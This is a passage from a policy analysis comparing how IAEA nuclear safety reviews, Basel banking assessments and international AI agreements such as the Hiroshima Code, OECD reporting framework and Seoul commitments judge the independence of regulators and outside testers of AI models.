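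The final report usually arrives about three months later. The IAEA sent Japan's on 6 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). The host then decides how to respond. Lithuania's regulator published a report with five recommendations and eight suggestions, and promised the government an action plan (VATESI, *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026). A follow-up mission usually checks progress a few years later. One visited Belgium in March 2026 to look at the response to a 2023 review (Dalton, *IAEA Praises Belgium’s Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*, 2026).

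### Hungary and the IAEA's own regulator

Hungary's regulator did well in a review in October 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the reviewers singled out its special legal status of reporting directly to parliament, which in their view allows "a high level of effective independence". They also noted that its resources had grown with the nuclear industry and urged the government to keep supporting it. Reporting to parliament protects a regulator well from an energy ministry, but less well from a parliamentary majority that wants new reactors, and Hungary is building two.

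In 2024 the IAEA had a team of ten foreign experts and two of its own staff members review its internal regulator. The regulator, who is also on the IAEA's staff, oversees radiation safety at the agency's laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco. According to the IAEA, the team found a well-established system, but advised the agency to consider formalising its arrangements for continued regulatory independence and to review whether the regulator had enough people and money.

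This suggests the regulator's independence rested partly on custom, even inside the organisation that publishes the standard. Custom can work well for years, but a new director could change it without breaking any rule. UK AISI, which has no statute, is in a similar position with its ministers.

### The 2007 verdict on Japan

In 2007, Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to its report on Fukushima, the government had set up NISA within the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE), which planned the national energy supply. ANRE was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and both promoted nuclear power.

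The ten reviewers, from nine countries, spent six days in Japan that June and described the arrangement accurately in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). They also quoted the requirement they had to apply, paragraph 2.2 of GS-R-1, which GSR Part 1 later replaced. It required a regulator to be effectively independent of organisations that promoted nuclear technology or were responsible for facilities, so that it could make judgements "without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety".

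The team concluded that NISA "is effectively independent from ANRE" and met the requirement. Its only proposal on independence was a suggestion that the legislation could reflect this more clearly in future. Independence was not among the three major findings in the summary or the five matters the team thought deserved high priority.

The finding covered only independence from ANRE, but the clause also covered METI, which promoted nuclear power too, and the power companies. The evidence was thin as well. The team pointed out that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promoting nuclear power, and that METI had based its strategic plan on that priority. These facts concern formal independence, but the reviewers treated them as proof of actual independence.

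People's careers offered evidence of whether NISA was independent in practice. Its head in 2011 was a long-serving ministry official, and the ministry's top civil servant was a former head of NISA, according to Eco-Business' *Japan’s nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done*. A survey had found that about 70 former elite officials took executive posts at electricity companies over 50 years. The 2007 team could not have known who would hold these jobs in 2011, but it could have asked how often staff moved between the regulator, the ministry and the companies.

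The parliamentary inquiry relied on evidence of this more practical kind. Its members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. After 900 hours of hearings, they found that NISA's relationship with TEPCO, the plant's owner, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The inquiry had hindsight and far more time, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the reviewers. But none of its members had to worry about the same questions being asked of their own regulator.

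The reviewers were more to blame for the failure than the text. The 2007 clause was short but clear, and a strict reading would have raised serious doubts about NISA, a regulator inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The word "effectively", which is still in Requirement 4, allowed a generous reading. The newer text is fuller and explicitly covers pressure from government departments, but a team willing to accept a legal duty as proof of independence could pass NISA under it too.

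### In defence of the reviews

In the 2007 report, the IAEA describes its review service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and as a way for regulators to learn from each other that accepts different national approaches. The IAEA never promised to detect capture, and a six-day visit within a scope the host has agreed is poorly suited to doing so.

Japan also ignored much of what the reviewers did find. They wrote that responsibilities for safety "seem intertwined" among several bodies and recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked NISA's licensing work, but little happened. According to Claims Journal (2016), a Japanese regulator who assisted the next review said that the 2007 team had also raised the weakness of inspections and that Japan had never acted on it. In June 2011 the IAEA's director general was still hoping to arrange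 a follow-up. That month, Japan's industry minister admitted that the country had not made proper use of the IAEA's advice.

An IAEA expert team was blunter after the accident, telling Japan to preserve regulatory independence "in all circumstances", as The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported. The government committed to separating the regulator from the ministry.

This defence is persuasive on inspections and on the confusion of roles, where Japan was warned and did nothing. It's much less persuasive on independence, because the reviewers told Japan that it already met the standard, which gave the government no reason to move its regulator out of the ministry.

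Governments quote the results of these reviews as verdicts, even though the reviews are meant for mutual learning. In March 2026, Japan's ambassador cited that year's mission as having observed a highly independent regulator (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Anyone who sets up reviews of AI testing bodies should expect ministers and companies to use the reports in the same way, even if the introduction describes their purpose as learning.

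Governments volunteer for these reviews, so a team that embarrasses its hosts could make other governments less willing to request one. There is no evidence that this incentive softened the 2007 report, but it resembles the one Wählisch worries about at UK AISI, where a tester depends on the goodwill of the company it tests.

### Japan's new regulator

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in September 2012. The NRA's first full review, in January 2016, was much wider in scope than NISA's in 2007, covering research reactors, waste, the fuel cycle and emergency preparedness, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). The reviewers listed the swift creation of an independent regulator with stronger powers as a good practice. The team leader, Philippe Jamet of the French regulator,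 said that the NRA had "demonstrated its independence and transparency", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*. The pool of peers is small, and Jamet had also given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission's final meeting, when he was a director at the IAEA.

The 2016 team was tougher on inspections. Jamet complained that Japan's rules were too rigid and that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want". This time Japan acted. World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reports that a follow-up team in 2020 found that it had strengthened inspections. The review system had achieved little after 2007, but it worked well once Japan wanted to change and agreed to a second visit.

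In 2026 the reviewers praised the NRA's leadership and the transparency of its decisions. They proposed a multi-year staffing strategy so that the regulator keeps the expertise it needs for independent decisions, and they wanted the government to give it more flexibility in recruiting and moving staff. They also found that the NRA could more consistently apply a graded approach, in which the strictness of regulation depends on the risk. Supporters of lighter rules soon used this finding. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reported on proposals that endorse the graded approach and would also lengthen the intervals between periodic inspections.

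The day after the reviewers arrived, the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC published *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), which objects to the NRA's use of staff on loan from regulated companies and their subcontractors. These people work in the NRA's licensing departments as well as its research departments, and their number has risen significantly since 2012. CNIC concedes that they are not a particularly high share of the NRA's 1,064 employees, and notes that a rule bars them from handling work related to the company that sent them.

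That rule addresses the most obvious danger, but it doesn't fully satisfy paragraph 2.10, which bars staff from having any indirect interest in regulated companies. Someone who expects to return to one power company may be reluctant to support a costly rule that would apply to all of them. Yet banning such staff could leave the regulator without enough people who understand reactors. Hideaki Shiroyama, a specialist in nuclear regulation at the University of Tokyo, told Eco-Business in 2011 that Japan's nuclear experts had often worked for reactor makers or power companies. AI testing bodies have the same difficulty, since much of the expertise they need is inside frontier developers.

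The best evidence of the NRA's actual independence is its response to a case that became public just before the mission. In January 2026 the power company Chubu Electric disclosed misconduct in the earthquake analysis for its Hamaoka plant, and the NRA confirmed that the company had deliberately manipulated data. The NRA stopped reviewing the applications for two reactors, ordered the company to report on what had happened and began an inspection. It also put most of the plant's other applications on hold unless they would reduce risk. The case also suggests weaknesses in the NRA's technical checks, because the applications had been under review for about a decade and the investigation began with a tip-off.

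## How bank reviews grade a supervisor's independence

Bank assessors, unlike nuclear reviewers, give grades as well as recommendations. They give a country's system one of four grades on each of the 29 Basel Core Principles. Principle 2 covers the supervisor's independence, and countries do worse on it than on any other principle.

### Who writes the standard and who applies it

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, first issued the Core Principles in 1997 and revised them substantially in 2012. In April 2022 it formed a task force to update them. The task force included staff from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which use the principles to assess countries, and officials from countries outside the Committee, according to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*. The Committee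 approved the new text in February 2024 after a three-month public consultation. Supervisors from around the world endorsed it at a conference in Basel on 24–25 April, and the Committee put it into effect immediately.

In July 2024 IMF staff asked their Executive Board to endorse the new version for future assessments. The IMF's support matters because the Committee can't enforce its own standard and relies on its members' commitment and peer pressure, as Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) explain in *Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision*. Assessments are also voluntary. The IMF must regularly examine the financial stability of 47 members with especially important financial sectors, but even they can decline an assessment against the Basel principles. Some countries instead get a "focused review" without grades.

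IMF staff don't supervise banks, so they have less reason than nuclear reviewers to be lenient with a colleague. But the group of people involved is still small. Katharine Seal, one of the two IMF assessors of Switzerland in 2024, also helped prepare the paper that presented the new principles to the Executive Board.

### The nine criteria in Principle 2

Principle 2 requires operational independence, transparent processes, sound governance, budgets that do not undermine autonomy, adequate resources, accountability and legal protection. "Operational" independence means that the supervisor is free to decide how to do its job, while the legislature decides what the job is. The Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) breaks the principle down into nine essential criteria:

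1. Legislation must set out the supervisor's independence, accountability and governance, and these must be public. Neither government nor industry may interfere in a way that compromises its independence. It must have full discretion over prudential policy (the rules that keep banks sound) and over its actions towards individual banks.
2. The process for appointing and removing the head and the members of the governing body must be transparent. The head must have a minimum term. Apart from reasons specified in law, only incapacity or misconduct can justify early removal, and the public must learn the reason.
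3. The supervisor must publish its objectives, answer for its performance through a transparent framework and regularly announce its priorities.
4. Its internal procedures must produce timely decisions at the right level of seniority, with a faster route for emergencies. Responsibilities must be clear, and there must be internal checks and balances. The structure of the governing body must avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest.
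5. The supervisor and its staff must have credibility based on professionalism and integrity. It needs rules on conflicts of interest and on the use of information that staff obtain through work, with sanctions for breaking them.
6. The supervisor must have adequate resources, and the way it gets its money must not undermine its autonomy. Its budget must cover enough skilled staff, salaries that attract and keep them, outside experts, training, technology and travel.
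7. Every year it must compare the skills of its staff with its future needs and act on any gaps.
8. It must take account of each bank's riskiness and importance when it allocates resources.
9. The law must protect the supervisor and its staff against lawsuits over what they do, or fail to do, in good faith. They must also have protection against the cost of defending themselves. This covers outside professionals who work for the supervisor, and it continues after someone leaves.

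Basel's criterion on conflicts of interest is looser than the IAEA's ban on staff having interests in the companies they regulate, because it requires rules and sanctions but leaves their content to each country. For example, it sets no waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at a bank. Basel is more specific about the head's term of office and legal costs.

Some of the criteria have little to do with outside pressure. A supervisor could neglect its annual skills review and still be independent, but that failure would count towards the same grade as interference by a minister.

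The text on independence changed more in 2012 than in 2024. Dordevic and colleagues note that after the financial crisis, the Committee added guidance on operational independence and stated explicitly that a supervisor's main task is to keep banks safe and sound. The 2024 revision concentrated on subjects such as climate risk, digital finance and banks' ability to withstand disruption, and the IMF's list of the main changes does not include Principle 2. The principle's nine criteria still cover the same subjects, but the new wording extends the supervisor's discretion to prudential policy, adds that it should announce its priorities and covers internal checks in more detail.

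### From evidence to a grade

The standard has two types of criteria. Essential criteria are a minimum for every country, and additional criteria are best practice for countries with more complex banks. A country is graded on the essential criteria alone unless it asks to be graded on both. Principle 2, which covers independence, has no additional criteria, so this choice doesn't affect the grade for independence.

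The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines the four grades as follows.

| Grade | When assessors give it |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the essential criteria that apply to it, without significant deficiencies. |
| Largely compliant | The shortcomings are minor and raise no concern about the authority's ability and clear intent to comply fully within a set time. |
| Materially non-compliant | The shortcomings are severe despite formal rules, and supervision has clearly been ineffective, practice is weak, or there is doubt that the authority can comply. |
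| Non-compliant | The country has not substantively implemented the principle, fails several essential criteria, or has manifestly ineffective supervision. |

The gap between "largely compliant" and "materially non-compliant" is wide, and the Committee admits that choosing between them can be difficult. It deliberately left out a middle grade "to force the assessors to make a clear statement". This is worth copying, because assessors with a middle grade would probably use it whenever a finding was awkward.

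The definitions fit independence less well than, say, the supervision of credit risk. They refer to the authority's ability and intent to comply, but a supervisor can't rewrite the law that lets a minister dismiss its head. Basel puts the government's duties and the supervisor's under one grade, whereas the IAEA separates them. It asks assessors to name the institution that should act on each recommendation.

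The supervisor should assess itself against the principles before a mission. The Committee recommends two outside assessors with strong backgrounds in supervision. They need access to laws, policies, internal guidelines and, where possible, the supervisor's own assessments of individual banks. They should also meet ministries, bankers and auditors, because supervisors may be the last to notice or admit that they have become too close to the industry. Reports usually omit interviewees' names to encourage candour.

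Assessors have to establish that the country applies its laws and regulations in practice, because having them is not enough to satisfy the criteria. They ask how often the supervisor has ordered corrections, how often it inspects banks and how many licence applications it has turned down. If the authorities withhold information, the assessors should state this in their report and explain how it may have affected the findings. Under these rules, the 2007 team in Japan could not have accepted a legal duty to put safety first as proof that the nuclear regulator was independent.

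Assessors also have to ignore reforms that are not yet in force when they grade a system. They may praise a bill before parliament in their comments, but a government cannot improve its grade by promising reform.

The supervisor then has a right of reply. It receives a full written draft, discusses the findings with the team and can write a short response for the report. The report must record any remaining disagreement, but the assessment must not turn into a negotiation. This is a fair balance because the supervisor can correct mistakes in public and readers can see which findings it disputes.

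### Switzerland's grade and the reasons for it

In 2014 the IMF assessed Switzerland as "materially noncompliant" with Principle 2 (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, *Good Supervision*, 2023). The assessors found that the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had too few resources for its tasks.

The IMF returned for three weeks in October and November 2024. *Switzerland Financial Sector Assessment Program* (Seal and O'Doherty, 2025) describes in detail what was still wrong with FINMA's independence and resources.

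On independence, the assessors object that the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, approves FINMA's strategic objectives. They call this "an infringement of the supervisory authority's operational autonomy". In their view, parliament should set FINMA's mandate and hold it to account, but the government should not adjust FINMA's strategy from time to time. They also repeated the IMF's 2019 recommendation that the Federal Council give up its final say over FINMA's annual report, staff rules and fees. FINMA's staff told them that the approval process ran smoothly. That may be true, but a supervisor that wants its objectives approved has a reason to propose ones the government will like.

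FINMA can in principle set its own budget, but its resources stayed broadly flat from 2012 to 2021, then grew by about 10% a year from 2022. In 2024 it had an average of 695 staff to cover banks and all its other responsibilities. It examined the largest banks closely but had very little contact with medium-sized and small ones, relying heavily on audit firms to check them. Auditors can establish whether a bank has the required controls, but they can't deal with bad management.

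Seal and O'Doherty trace the understaffing to a culture that favours competitiveness and low costs, backed by strong industry lobbying. FINMA had the legal authority to hire more people but did not use it. The Federal Council's control over fees and staff rules added to the pressure, as did a legal duty to consider the burden of regulation.

FINMA's case shows the gap between formal and actual independence. The law gave FINMA control of its budget, but it limited itself, so no one needed to overrule it. An AI testing body could likewise limit itself by never asking for access that it expects a developer to refuse. Its contracts would not reveal this, and the only evidence would be the tests it never tried to run.

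The case also shows that a bad grade can achieve little. FINMA's resources did not begin to grow until eight years after the 2014 assessment, a year before the crisis that ended in Credit Suisse's merger with UBS. By contrast, political attention to supervision rose sharply after the crisis, and the government proposed stronger powers for FINMA.

### How countries do on Principle 2

The IMF keeps the grades in a database, so its staff can compare the principles. Dordevic and colleagues studied 47 assessments from 2012 to 2019, covering 18 advanced economies and 29 emerging and developing ones. Principle 2 had the largest share of countries with either of the two lowest grades. Nearly a quarter of the 47 countries had one of those grades for liquidity risk, the principle on whether banks can meet sudden demands for cash. Adrian and colleagues extended the sample to 60 assessments, up to June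 2023, and again found that Principle 2 was the least well met.

Adrian and Narain (2019) wrote in *Let Bank Supervisors Do Their Jobs* that almost no country was fully compliant on independence and resources. The weaknesses affect both rich and poor countries, and supervisors inside and outside central banks.

Dordevic and colleagues also searched the assessors' written comments for recurring problems, because grades alone don't explain why countries fail. The most common problem was a lack of operational independence. Many countries had no clear criteria for appointing or dismissing the head of the supervisor, or did not apply them openly. Some governing bodies had too many ministers or government appointees. In other countries, politicians had to approve supervisory decisions or could overturn them. Politicians sometimes controlled the budget even when banks paid for supervision through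 fees, so charging the industry does not by itself free a supervisor from the government. In the larger sample, nearly a fifth of countries gave supervisors no legal protection or had significant gaps in it.

These countries are not a random sample. The assessors wrote their comments to explain shortcomings and recommend changes, so the comments play down strengths. The ranking of the principles is more reliable, since any general harshness by the assessors would have affected all 29.

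There is also some evidence that the grade matters. Dordevic and colleagues compared grades with data on 8,590 banks in 26 countries. They measured each bank's stability by its Z-score, an estimate of how far its profits would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, before its capital ran out. A grade one step higher on Principle 2 was associated with a Z-score about twice as high. This correlation was considerably weaker for the largest banks and for foreign-owned ones. That is a reason for caution in applying the result to AI, where testing bodies deal with a few very large companies, often from abroad.

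### What a grade allows that a list of recommendations does not

Grades on a common scale let reviewers compare countries and follow one country over time. The number of IAEA recommendations can't be compared this way, because a longer list might come from a worse regulator, a wider review or a more thorough team. The IMF used grades to show that governments had made good progress on rules for banks' capital since the financial crisis but much less on the independence of the people enforcing them. This gives reformers a clear priority, and an individual government can't dismiss the finding as one team's opinion.

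The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says that assessments are not meant to rank countries and that one country's assessment is not directly comparable with another's. A country with many large international banks has to do more to be graded "compliant" than one with a few simple banks. Assessments also date from different years and involve judgement. The Committee therefore wants readers to focus on the commentary instead of counting grades.

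People still make comparisons despite that warning. FINMA's *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund* calls the IMF's programme "the most comprehensive international comparison". Grades seem most trustworthy across a large group of countries, where differences between teams partly cancel out, and least trustworthy for ranking two countries whose grades differ by one step.

The IMF and World Bank leave grades out of their summary reports, on the grounds that nobody can properly understand the grades without the full commentary. If the detailed assessment is not published, the summary must accompany the other reports on the country's financial system. The public may therefore learn the assessors' views but not the grades.

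Grading also takes a lot of time. The Swiss assessment is more than 280 pages long, and FINMA sent the IMF several hundred pages of answers for the wider programme. A state AI institute with a small staff could not spare that much time, so a graded review of AI testing bodies would need far fewer criteria than the Basel principles have.

### How a grade can hide a weakness

Principle 2 combines independence, governance, resources and legal protection in one grade. "Materially non-compliant" could mean that ministers overrule the supervisor or that it has too few staff, and these problems need quite different remedies. Switzerland's 2014 grade appeared under a heading that begins with "Independence", so someone who saw only the grade might have guessed political interference, but the assessors had reported a shortage of resources.

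Good grades can also be misleading. Dordevic and colleagues note that a country can have a known weakness and still be graded "compliant" or "largely compliant" if the assessors think it has little effect. Assessors also try not to penalise a country twice for the same problem, so one that affects several principles may count against only one of them. Dordevic and colleagues warn that a country can then be "compliant" with a principle while failing some of its criteria. The Swiss report places its concern that competitiveness had made FINMA's mandate less clear under Principle 1, on powers and objectives. That concern also affects independence, because a supervisor that has to consider the industry's competitiveness will find it harder to resist the industry's lobbying.

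A grade also goes out of date, and it can be wrong from the start. The 2008 crisis exposed weaknesses that earlier assessments had missed. In 2014 the IMF's assessors reported no problem with how quickly Swiss banks responded to FINMA. Ten years later Seal and O'Doherty saw ample evidence of slow responses and concluded that discipline in the banks had deteriorated. They are probably right, but the 2014 team may not have looked hard enough.

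A supervisor can also choose how to present the results of its review. Seal and O'Doherty's main finding was that gaps in FINMA's legal powers limited its ability to supervise banks effectively. FINMA's *International affairs* summarises the wider IMF review under a heading that begins "Positive result". The review covered more than banking, so the heading may be fair overall, but someone who read only the heading would miss the most important criticism of bank supervision.

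A government power over the supervisor that has never been used is the hardest weakness to grade. In Australia, a minister can direct the banking supervisor on its policies, though no minister had done so when the IMF examined this power. Canada's finance ministry can override its supervisor's judgement in certain key areas, though this had not caused a practical problem either. The IMF's assessors were right to raise the Australian power anyway, because a supervisor may avoid decisions that would provoke a minister into using it.

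Ministers' power to redirect or close UK AISI raises the same difficulty. An assessor who looked only at practice might grade the institute well until a minister intervened, while one who looked only at the law would mark it down even if no minister ever did. Basel tells assessors to consider both, but readers can't tell from its single grade whether the law or the practice was the problem.

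## What the Hiroshima Process, the OECD principles and the Seoul commitments supply

The main international agreements on AI are mostly for the companies that build the models, whereas the IAEA and Basel standards are for the bodies that oversee nuclear plants and banks. The AI agreements come from the G7's Hiroshima Process, the OECD (a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries) and the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Several call for outside testing, and some specify that it should be independent, but none gives a rule for judging whether a tester is independent. The OECD's older guidance on regulators, which is not about AI, is more useful to a drafter.

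### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That October they published its main text for developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code is voluntary guidance for organisations that build the most advanced systems. These organisations may include universities and public bodies as well as companies.

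Under the first of the Code's 11 actions, developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests should take place at several stages, above all before release, and cover dangers such as help with building weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

The Code has nothing more on testers' independence. The G7 did not define "independent", and in this phrase the word may mean little more than "from outside the company". A consultancy that a developer had briefed, supervised and promised a bonus for good results could arguably qualify. The Code doesn't cover a tester's right to publish either. Under Action 3 the developer reports the results of its evaluations and red-teaming, so the public gets the developer's account of what the testers found.

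Other parts of the Code are more promising. The G7 described it as a "living document", for use while governments develop more lasting rules. Action 10 encourages developers to contribute to international technical standards, including standards for their testing methods, so a company that helped write a standard for testers could fairly claim to be following the Code. The G7 also promised tools for monitoring whether developers follow it.

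### The OECD's reporting framework

The monitoring tool, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, arrived about 16 months later. G7 ministers committed to it in Trento in March 2024, the OECD piloted it that summer, and the finished version appeared at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Developers fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

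The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, one of which asked whether the developer used "external independent expertise" to assess risks "and if yes, how". Developers could decide for themselves what counted as independent, but the "how" gave them a reason to describe their arrangements with testers.

Many answers in the first round lacked detail. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answered the questions on how the company classifies and identifies risks by directing readers to its website. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and found most answers too general to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures on how well these worked, and often didn't separate what they already did from what they planned.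 Some of the model developers under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework, which aims to attract small and medium-sized firms and is simpler, with tick boxes replacing much of the free text. In the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a developer that ticks "Independent third-party red teaming" must then say whether any national institute from the Network took part. Another question, on how the organisation decides to release a model, lists independent external testing as one example of the evidence the organisation might require.

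The question about national institutes is an improvement because outsiders can now see which developers claim to have worked with one. The new version is weaker than the old on private testers because a tick box has replaced the question about how the developer uses them. The questions on testing don't cover who chose the tests, who paid for them or who could publish the results. A developer could tick the box even if the testing firm gets most of its income from that developer.

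The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement that the questionnaire would record as a single "yes". Google DeepMind's outside testers have the important freedom to choose their own methods, but the company pays them, and its own experts rate how serious the findings are and write the reports. An assessor would want to mark these facts separately.

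The OECD also checks very little. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that an organisation must attest that its answers are accurate and must report at least once every 12 months. Staff verify that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or for acting against its own report. Nobody at the OECD looks for such cases, so it would have to hear about them from someone else. The tester would be the obvious one to object to a false account of a test, if its contract allowed it to speak.

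### The OECD AI Principles

Governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the OECD AI Principles, in 2019 and revised it in 2024. It is not legally binding. Five of its ten principles are for "AI actors", the people and organisations actively involved in an AI system's life cycle, and the other five are recommendations to governments.

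Under the accountability principle, AI actors answer for the proper functioning of AI systems, each according to its role. Under the 2024 version, they should also manage risks at every stage and keep track of data, processes and decisions so that others can analyse what a system did. Those records would be very useful to an outside tester, but the principle gives a tester no right to see them.

The OECD includes testing in the AI system lifecycle, so an outside tester is arguably an AI actor too and would be accountable for its work. That would not guarantee its independence, because a tester that followed the developer's instructions on every point could still be accountable if it could explain what it did and on whose orders.

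The OECD recommendations to governments do not address what a public testing body needs in order to resist pressure from a company or a minister, even though governments fund the state institutes and appoint their heads. They cover investment in research, the conditions for AI businesses, policy and regulation, skills, and international cooperation. The closest they come to testing is a suggestion that governments consider controlled environments where developers can try out new systems, which mainly help products reach the market. They also include promoting international technical standards. The follow-up, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), is again for businesses.

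### The Seoul texts

The AI Seoul Summit produced one set of promises by companies and three texts by governments. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more joined later. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

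Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, companies assessing risks should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The external evaluations may come from "independent third-party evaluators", the companies' home governments, or "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Companies therefore decide when to consider the results, though governments have some say in which outside bodies are suitable.

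A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for most leading developers is the United States. The commitments therefore don't guarantee UK AISI a role. It could count as an independent third party if the company thinks that appropriate, or as another suitable body if the US government does. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Neither that decision nor complying with the White House's request to hold back new models would break the Seoul commitments.

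Paragraph VIII is more useful. Under it, companies should explain "how, if at all, external actors" help to assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. Because of the words "if at all", a company could comply by saying that no outsiders were involved. The paragraph would be a reasonable disclosure rule if it dropped those words and required companies to describe the terms on which outsiders work.

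Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. Both are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the declaration, the leaders support AI safety institutes and other relevant bodies, "including supervisory bodies". They evidently knew that testers and supervisors could be different bodies, but they set no conditions for either.

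The declaration's annex, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), led to the Network. In it, the leaders acknowledge the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". Reproducibility protects independence to some extent, because someone else could repeat the test and expose a tester that skewed the result. For an unreleased model, though, the developer decides whether a second tester gets access.

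The ministers came closest to accepting a duty towards outside testers. They recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks, but only for models developed in their own jurisdictions, and few or none are developed in most of the 27 countries. They did not explain what would make an evaluation credible. The word "independent" appears only once in the three government texts, where the ministers use it to describe the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a research review by outside experts.

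| Text | Who it is for | Decisive words on outside testing | Usable as a criterion of independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct, 2023 | Developers of advanced AI | "independent external testing measures" | No, "independent" has no definition |
| OECD reporting framework, version 1, 2025 | Developers that choose to report | "external independent expertise", "and if yes, how" | No, but it invited developers to describe the arrangements |
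| OECD reporting framework, version 2.0, 2026 | Developers and users of AI systems that choose to report | "Independent third-party red teaming" (a tick box) | No, though it reveals which developers claim to work with state institutes |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | AI actors and governments | None on outside testers | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | "independent third-party evaluators", "as appropriate" | No, but paragraph VIII could become a disclosure rule |
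| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Ten governments and the EU | None, only support for institutes | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | The same governments | "reproducible body of evidence" | In part, since others can check a test they can repeat |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 governments and the EU | "credible external evaluations" | No, "credible" has no definition |

### Later summits, the G7 and the UN

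The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the OECD launched its questionnaire. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement, so any line in it about testers would have lacked their support.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced a new set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The OECD describes two of them in the notes to version 2.0. Companies are to publish statistics on how people use AI, and to work with local partners to evaluate their models in more languages and cultural settings. The second promise could bring in new testers, including national institutes in countries with little AI industry. As the OECD describes it, this promise covers what they would test, but the terms on which they work would still need to be settled. Kenya's limited part in the 2025 joint test shows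 why those terms matter.

The G7's main follow-up has been the questionnaire. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses existing research and does not test models or supervise those who do. Its members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments, and a drafter could copy that feature. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is the latest text to call for independent evaluation without defining it.

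### What a drafter could borrow from the AI texts

The reporting framework's strengths are a fixed set of questions, answers that anyone can read, a yearly cycle and a company's name on every report. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports that year, against 25 in 2025. A few additional questions would make them informative about testers:

- Who chose the tests?
- Who paid for them?
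- Did the tester need permission to publish?
- Has the developer refused or ended any tester's access in the past year?

In a related proposal, Bogen and colleagues want each report to show which parts were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. They also suggest asking whether a company's safety teams are independent of its product teams and of commercial pressure, but that question concerns the company's own staff.

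Testing bodies could answer the same questionnaire. If a developer reported that its testers were free to publish, and a tester reported that it had needed permission, readers would see the contradiction without the OECD verifying anything. This would take little effort, and a state institute could start without waiting for an agreement. It would work less well for a small evaluator whose contract forbids it to discuss the terms.

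The Seoul signatories are a ready-made list of companies to ask. At least six of the original 16 have filed an OECD report. The OECD's page names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, and *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) counts Google among the first reporters. Meta and xAI also signed at Seoul but are not on the OECD's list. Mistral AI, another signatory, pledged in May 2026 to report under version 2.0 but was not on the list six months later. The Seoul list also reaches beyond the G7's usual circle, with the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

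None of these texts comes with a list of testers. Anyone applying a standard would have to start by compiling one.

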